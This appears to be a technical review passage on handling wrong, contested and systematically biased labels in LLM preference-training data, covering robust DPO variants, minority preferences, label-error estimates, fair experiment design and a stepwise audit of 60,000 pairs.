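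Some pairs are hard because the two responses are almost equally good. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define difficulty as a small gap between the responses' quality ratings. About half the pairs in UltraFeedback have a gap below one point. DPO did worse on samples with smaller gaps, partly because it can lower the probability of both responses when they are similar. They therefore apply DPO to the clearer pairs first, then train the model to imitate the chosen response in the 7,387 closest ones. This two-step training did better than DPO on three benchmarks. Imitation also limits the harm from wrong labels in these close pairs, because it matters little which response the model imitates. It would be risky for a pair whose label may be flipped and whose responses clearly differ in quality.

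### When labellers honestly disagree

For many requests, no single label is correct. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Not counting slight differences, labellers disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. When the researchers read samples of these pairs, they most often traced the disagreement to response length (38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2). Other common causes were formatting and prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation.

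*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that fewer than 25% of the disagreements in these datasets should be attributed to pure annotation error. This is doubtful if it rests on the "errors" category in *Diverging Preferences*, which covers 14% and 24% of cases. That category describes mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, which some labellers miss or forgive, so neither figure measures the rate of annotation error.

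Other labelling tasks suggest that much disagreement is stable. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied 20,148 posts that three people each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. When two labellers disagreed only about whether a post was hateful or offensive, they had usually marked many of the same words as their reason, and sometimes exactly the same words. They had apparently read the post the same way but differed on what counts as hateful rather than offensive. With three labels per post, though, a single dissenting vote can still be a mistake.

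More labels per pair make it easier to tell a wrong label from a hard pair. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) treats dissent by at least two labellers as unlikely to be noise. If five people would all agree but each independently slips 5% of the time, exactly one dissents in 20% of cases, and two or more dissent in only 2%. Asking the same person again also helps, because a real preference should usually produce the same answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that a labeller has no real preference and answers only because the form requires it. Such a label is neither a mistake nor a minority view, and there is no benefit in keeping it.

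### Do robust losses silence minorities?

The charge is easiest to support for Adaptive-DPO, a method for image generators. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces it to give less weight both to labelling errors and to "valid but niche preferences". The paper's example of a niche preference is a pair for which 18 of 25 people preferred the left image, while the dataset's label favours the right one. If 28% of people prefer the right image and 5% of labels are flipped, Bayes' rule gives only a 12% chance that the label is wrong. Giving the pair less weight would therefore usually suppress a real preference.

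Ordinary preference training can already favour majorities, but some robust losses favour them more strongly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that ordinary DPO can suppress minority preferences and can favour a compromise that no group strongly likes. For the 18–7 split, DPO's best margin is 0.94, which preserves the 28% minority in the fitted probabilities. The sigmoid loss and Hölder-DPO at its default setting would, in the limit, fit only the majority.

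Much of the information about disagreement can also be lost before training, when a developer keeps only the majority vote. In the hate-speech study, a classifier trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 71% when it misclassified posts on the line between hateful and offensive. Training on the proportions of votes lowered this to 65% but did not significantly improve accuracy. Muhumuza and colleagues treat the lack of improvement as a failure, but they measured accuracy against the majority label, which gives no credit for representing the minority. For reward models, *Diverging Preferences* found that training on every individual vote didn't separate contested pairs from agreed ones. Models that predicted a range of rewards for each response separated them better.

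A second reply accepts the charge only for matters of taste. *Position* (2026) supports plural treatment of legitimate trade-offs between values, but only above an objective minimum standard. On this view, a robust loss is appropriate when some labellers preferred a false statement or a failed calculation, but not when they differ over the length of an answer. This is hard to apply because one dataset usually contains both kinds of pair, and a single pair sometimes involves both an error and a matter of taste.

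Knowing who gave each label helps more than any choice of loss. Suppose 5% of labellers belong to a group that prefers one response 90% of the time, while everyone else prefers it 1% of the time, so the overall probability of that preference is 5.5%. With a 5% flip rate, a label favouring the response has a 48% chance of being wrong if the labeller is unknown, but only a 0.6% chance if the labeller belongs to the group. An audit that ignores group membership could remove nearly all the evidence of the group's preference from the data.

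Developers who have such records can compare each label with others from the same person or group, or train for individual users. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*. They choose training pairs using an outside measure of how well each response suits a particular user, because the model's own likelihoods can be higher for responses that don't suit that person. Most public preference datasets record only one label or a consensus for each pair, so developers have to collect this information when the labels are made.

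## Testing whether a correction works

When a dataset has only one label per pair, researchers can't count the wrong labels directly. Instead, they compare each label with a second judgment of the same pair, and the error rate they find depends on whose judgment they use.

### How many labels are wrong

The slowest method is to have people reread the pairs. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (HH). By majority vote, the rejected response was better in 25% of the pairs, and both responses were bad in another 25%. Swapping labels could repair only the first group. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for that group's share runs from about 19% to 32%, though Hölder-DPO's estimate for this dataset was also about 25%. The three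 readers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers traced nearly all the low-agreement cases to subjective prompts or differing standards, so some of the pairs in the first group probably reflect differences in judgment rather than labeling errors.

Checking labels with a model is cheaper. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the labels of several open datasets with a reward model's scores. The figures in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* come from Cleanlab, software that flags labels to which a classifier assigns a low probability. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects rates from earlier work.

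| Dataset | Rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 25% | Readers prefer the rejected response |
| HH | 39% | Cleanlab flags |
| SHP | 48% | Cleanlab flags |
| UltraFeedback | 6% | Cleanlab flags |
| HelpSteer | 4% | Cleanlab flags |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1% | Cleanlab flags |
| UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, TuluDPO, ORPO | 20–30% | A reward model prefers the rejected response |
| TL;DR | 21–27% | Reward models disagree with the reference labels |

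The Cleanlab figures are poor estimates of label error. Cleanlab checked 321,600 HH samples, about twice the number of training pairs, so it apparently evaluated each response on its own. A good response can lose to a better one, so "chosen" is hard to predict from a single response even when every label is correct. This may be why HH and SHP, whose labels come from comparisons, have far higher Cleanlab rates than the three datasets that score each response separately.

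Fein and Aranguiz-Dias cite the often-quoted range of 20–40% as the share of alignment data that is noisy. The range comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler, but most of the figures in their table describe labels from reward models and AI judges, so they don't measure errors in human labels.

Agreement among AI judges is only modest evidence that a label is right. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, labels matched the human consensus in 77.4% of cases when three AI judges agreed and 57.9% when they split. Human readers reached a consensus on only 31 of the agreed pairs and 19 of the split ones, so the difference could be chance.

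Human consistency also varies widely. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 across 40,476 samples, but this kappa gives partial credit for near agreement, so it isn't comparable with the 0.46 above. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that the typical labeller in PRISM, another human dataset, gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar prompts they had rated. The prompts were not identical, so some of those differences may be legitimate.

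### What noise costs

Gao, Alon and Metzler also measured how noise affects training, using models that are now old and small. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to label pairs of responses from a 770-million-parameter model, and treated those labels as correct. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained the smaller model on them with DPO, and used the reward model to compare its answers with the ones it gave before DPO.

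Adding ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise, but it made the model worse when the labels were entirely random.

This shape fits the earlier calculation for random flips. The number of pairs needed to match clean labels rises steeply as the noise rate nears one half, and at 45% noise it is 100 times as many. With plenty of data, the loss of signal has little visible effect until that multiple becomes very large.

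The researchers tried uniform random flips and two kinds of noise concentrated on close pairs. At equal rates, all three did similar harm, although errors on close pairs should do less harm. The flat part of the curve may hide the difference at low rates, and at high rates any kind of noise must also spread to clear pairs.

Keeping only pairs with a large reward gap helped against errors on close pairs, even when it discarded more than half the data. It didn't help against uniform flips, which affect clear and close pairs equally often. This filter had an unrealistic advantage because it used the same reward model that supplied the true labels and scored the results.

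Newer models also lose performance faster as noise rises. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports win rates against the supervised fine-tuned model, averaged here over two sets of results per model.

| Model and method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 78.8 | 72.5 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, robust DPO | 87.0 | 86.4 | 80.9 |
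| Llama-3.2-3B, Dr. DPO | 87.5 | 86.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, DPO | 74.7 | 66.8 | 56.4 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, robust DPO | 81.6 | 72.7 | 69.2 |

### Designing a fair test

A test of a new loss needs at least four runs, with DPO and the new method each trained on clean and on corrupted labels. The clean runs show whether the new method does worse than DPO when there is nothing to correct, and how much of its advantage is unrelated to the planted flips. On Llama, robust DPO beat DPO by 17.9 points with 40% of labels flipped, but it already led by 8.2 points with none flipped. Only the other 10 points or so are evidence that it corrects planted flips.

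Luo and colleagues compared each method with DPO trained on uncorrupted UltraFeedback labels, so a win rate of 50% would mean full recovery. DPO had an average win rate of 40.7% over flip rates of 10% to 30%, compared with 45.3% for robust DPO and 36.8% for conservative DPO. Robust DPO recovered about half of the loss. The win rate of their own reliability-weighted method rose from 53.4% to 55.1% as the flip rate increased. Undoing the flips could at best bring the win rate to 50%, so some of the gain must have another source, perhaps smoother training or the correction of errors in the original labels. Running the new method on the uncorrupted labels would help to separate this gain from the effect of undoing the flips.

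"Clean" usually means only that nobody has added errors. *PLC-DPO*, for example, starts from UltraFeedback's labels as they are. If 10% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, randomly flipping 30% of all labels gives a true error rate of 34% rather than 40%, because some flips correct existing errors.

Every method should have the same tuning budget and be tuned on trusted labels that the final test doesn't reuse. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. For methods that needed a removal rate, they tried four rates and reported the best result, which favours those methods over alternatives with nothing to tune.

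Each repeated run of an experiment should retrain the model. Xu and colleagues averaged accuracy over five runs, each with a different random sample of 1,000 test pairs. Resampling the test pairs measures uncertainty from the choice of test pairs, but not variation between training runs. Using more test prompts also reduces uncertainty. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3.5 points with 200 prompts and 1.1 points with 2,000.

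The judge should be independent of the labels and the filter. In Yeh and Li's benchmark, GPT-4o judged the trained models and was also used, with the same prompt, as the judge in two of the cleaning methods. A separate reward model provided a useful check. On UltraFeedback, removing the pairs with the smallest reward gaps produced a "win-tie rate" of 68%, but average reward fell from 4.11 to 3.89. Because ties count as successes, a model with the same answers as the baseline would score 100%, so a rate above 50% doesn't necessarily mean an improvement.

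### Why random flips flatter some methods

Robust DPO assumes that labels are flipped at random, so its formula is correct in a test that plants random flips. Suppose the longer response is better in 800 of 1,000 pairs and the shorter one is better in the other 200. Random flips at a rate of 20% leave about 160 of those 200 labels favouring the shorter response, a share of 0.8. Robust DPO effectively replaces an observed share q with (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. This turns 0.8 into 1 and restores the correct preference.

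Now suppose the labeller always picks the longer response. The error rate is still 20%, but none of the 200 labels favours the shorter response. The formula turns q = 0 into −0.33, which is impossible for a share, and training pushes even harder towards the longer response than DPO would. A test with only random flips would miss this failure.

Yeh and Li found that robust DPO earned a lower average reward than DPO on each of four datasets without added flips, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on HH. Tuning may explain part of the gap, since *Unbiased Alignment* searched for the best settings for each baseline and found that robust DPO outperformed DPO even without added flips. A convincing test should therefore include random flips, flips that depend on the pair, and a systematic bias such as length, all at the same overall rate.

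### Pairs labelled by generator size

Machine-made pairs can have systematic faults even when most of their labels are right. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) studied the method of labeling a larger model's response as better than a smaller one's. They took the prompts from an Olmo 2 preference dataset, generated new responses with a single pair of models, and compared the results with the original data, which used many models and an AI judge.

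Suppose a style feature appears in a share p₁ of the larger model's responses and p₂ of the smaller model's. A classifier that sees only this feature can predict the label with accuracy

1/2 + |p₁ − p₂| / 2.

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone predict 75% of the labels. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't make bullet points less predictive. An average over the whole dataset can also hide such differences. If the larger model uses headings more often in mathematics and less often in code, the differences may cancel overall but remain easy to learn within each subject.

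Qwen3-4B's responses were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. Some Olmo 2 pairs had almost no difference in length but still trained models poorly. On mathematics problems, formatting alone separated the chosen from the rejected responses with an AUC of 0.83 for one Olmo 2 pair and 1.00 for another pair of models.

High training accuracy is weak evidence that a correction has worked. Models trained on single-pair data ranked their training pairs in the labelled order far more often than models trained on the original data, but did worse on benchmarks. For a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, the original data raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 on average.

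The experiment doesn't prove that style caused the poor results, because nobody removed the style differences and retrained. Using nine generators without a judge improved on the single pairs by 0.4 to 1.2 points for three of four models, but the results were still well below those from the judged data. Flipping labels wouldn't fix this problem, since the larger model's answer may well be the better one.

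### What open training projects do

Public accounts describe more work on selecting pairs than on changing the loss to allow for wrong labels. According to Curci and colleagues, the Olmo 3 developers used both AI-judged pairs and pairs labelled by generator size, and found that the two gave complementary signals. They also cite Tulu 3, an earlier open training recipe, as evidence that length-normalised DPO, which addresses length rather than wrong labels, works better than the original.

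Djuhera and colleagues built a training set from five open datasets by keeping well-written prompts and pairs whose label the reward model supported. Their first version raised the average score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model only from 54.0 to 54.2, and lowered its scores for instruction following and code. The filter had cut the share of information-seeking prompts from 48.6% to 28.5%. Adding back mathematics, code and instruction-following pairs raised the average to 56.0, and the dataset was still 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five originals.

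These accounts don't mention a robust loss, but they cover only a small part of current practice. Djuhera and colleagues note that most leading developers don't disclose their preference pairs, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites evidence that reports on major models since 2022 have included almost no information about annotators' backgrounds or training.

### An order of checks for 60,000 pairs

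Suppose a developer has 60,000 pairs and suspects that some of them are damaging a model. The numbers below are illustrative.

1. Log margins and gradient norms. Compute held-out margins by scoring each half of the data with a model trained on the other half. Also compute gradient norms for a random sample of 5,000 pairs at several checkpoints of an ordinary training run.

2. Measure concentration with the top-1% share and the effective number of pairs. If the top 50 of the 5,000 pairs hold 3% of the total norm, no small group dominates. If they hold 30%, compare the norms with the pair weights, as before, to tell contradicted labels from unusual responses. Then try to predict the labels from length and formatting alone, separately for each type of task. High accuracy suggests a systematic shortcut.

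3. Inspect the top pairs by hand. Mix the 100 pairs with the largest norms, the 100 with the lowest held-out margins and 100 random pairs, and hide the labels from the readers. Let them answer "both are bad" or "equally good". The random pairs give a baseline, as in the earlier audit that found 47 mislabelled pairs among the top 100 and 13 among a random 100.

4. Estimate the noise rate from random pairs only. If readers reject 48 labels in a random 400, the estimate is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 16%, or roughly 5,500 to 9,300 pairs in the full dataset. With 12 rejected labels in 100, the interval would be 7% to 20%.

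The interval in step 4 doesn't account for readers' mistakes. If each reader independently errs on 8% of pairs, they would reject about 12% of labels even if the true noise rate were only 5%. Having two people read the same pairs gives an estimate of reader error, since readers with an 8% error rate would disagree on about 15% of pairs. Using an AI auditor doesn't remove the uncertainty. In *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), a held-out model agreed with 43 of 45 labels on product search results, which gives an interval of 85% to 99% for agreement. The paper calls this a consistency check, not an estimate of accuracy.

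5. Choose a remedy that fits the cause.

| What the readers find | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| A few wrong labels with very large gradients | Correct them by hand |
| Wrong labels with no visible pattern | Robust DPO with ε near the low end of the interval, or a redescending loss |
| Wrong labels with a shared cause | Relabel or remove the affected source |
| Correct labels on very long or unlikely responses | Length normalisation or per-pair clipping |
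| Two bad responses | Remove the pair or write new responses |
| Reasonable disagreement | Keep the pair and collect more labels |

Removing suspect pairs is usually safer than flipping them automatically. Yeh and Li used a majority vote of six reward models to find suspect pairs. Removing those pairs raised average reward on all four datasets. Flipping them raised the reward on HH from 6.00 to 7.01, but cut it on PKU-SafeRLHF from 6.32 to 3.18. *RLTHF* (2025) also found that flipping disputed labels helped on HH and TL;DR, but compared flipping only with leaving the labels unchanged.

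6. Retrain with all 60,000 pairs, without the flagged pairs, and without a random set of equal size. Use three seeds for each, draw a new random set for each seed, and keep the number of training steps the same.

Suppose the filter flags 3,000 pairs and 45% of them are mislabelled. If the original noise rate was 12%, removing all 3,000 lowers it only to 10.3%. That should raise the win rate by less than two points, based on the slope that Gao, Alon and Metzler measured. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1.5 points, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of 1.2 points, so this test could easily miss the gain. A much larger improvement would suggest that the flagged pairs had a disproportionate influence or did harm for some reason other than wrong labels.

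| Without flagged pairs | Without random pairs | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Unchanged | The flagged pairs were harmful on this test |
| Better | Equally better | Using less data helped, and the flags added nothing |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The pairs matter little, or the test is too small |
| Worse | Unchanged | The flagged pairs were useful and should go back |
| Worse | Equally worse | The model needs the data, so relabel instead of removing |

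Each comparison should also report results by type of task, including safety. If the average rises but instruction following falls, the filter may have removed too many instruction-following prompts, as in Djuhera and colleagues' first version. The developer can check by instead removing random pairs with the same mix of tasks as the flagged ones. If instruction following falls by the same amount, the change in the mix explains the loss, and restoring some instruction-following pairs should repair it.
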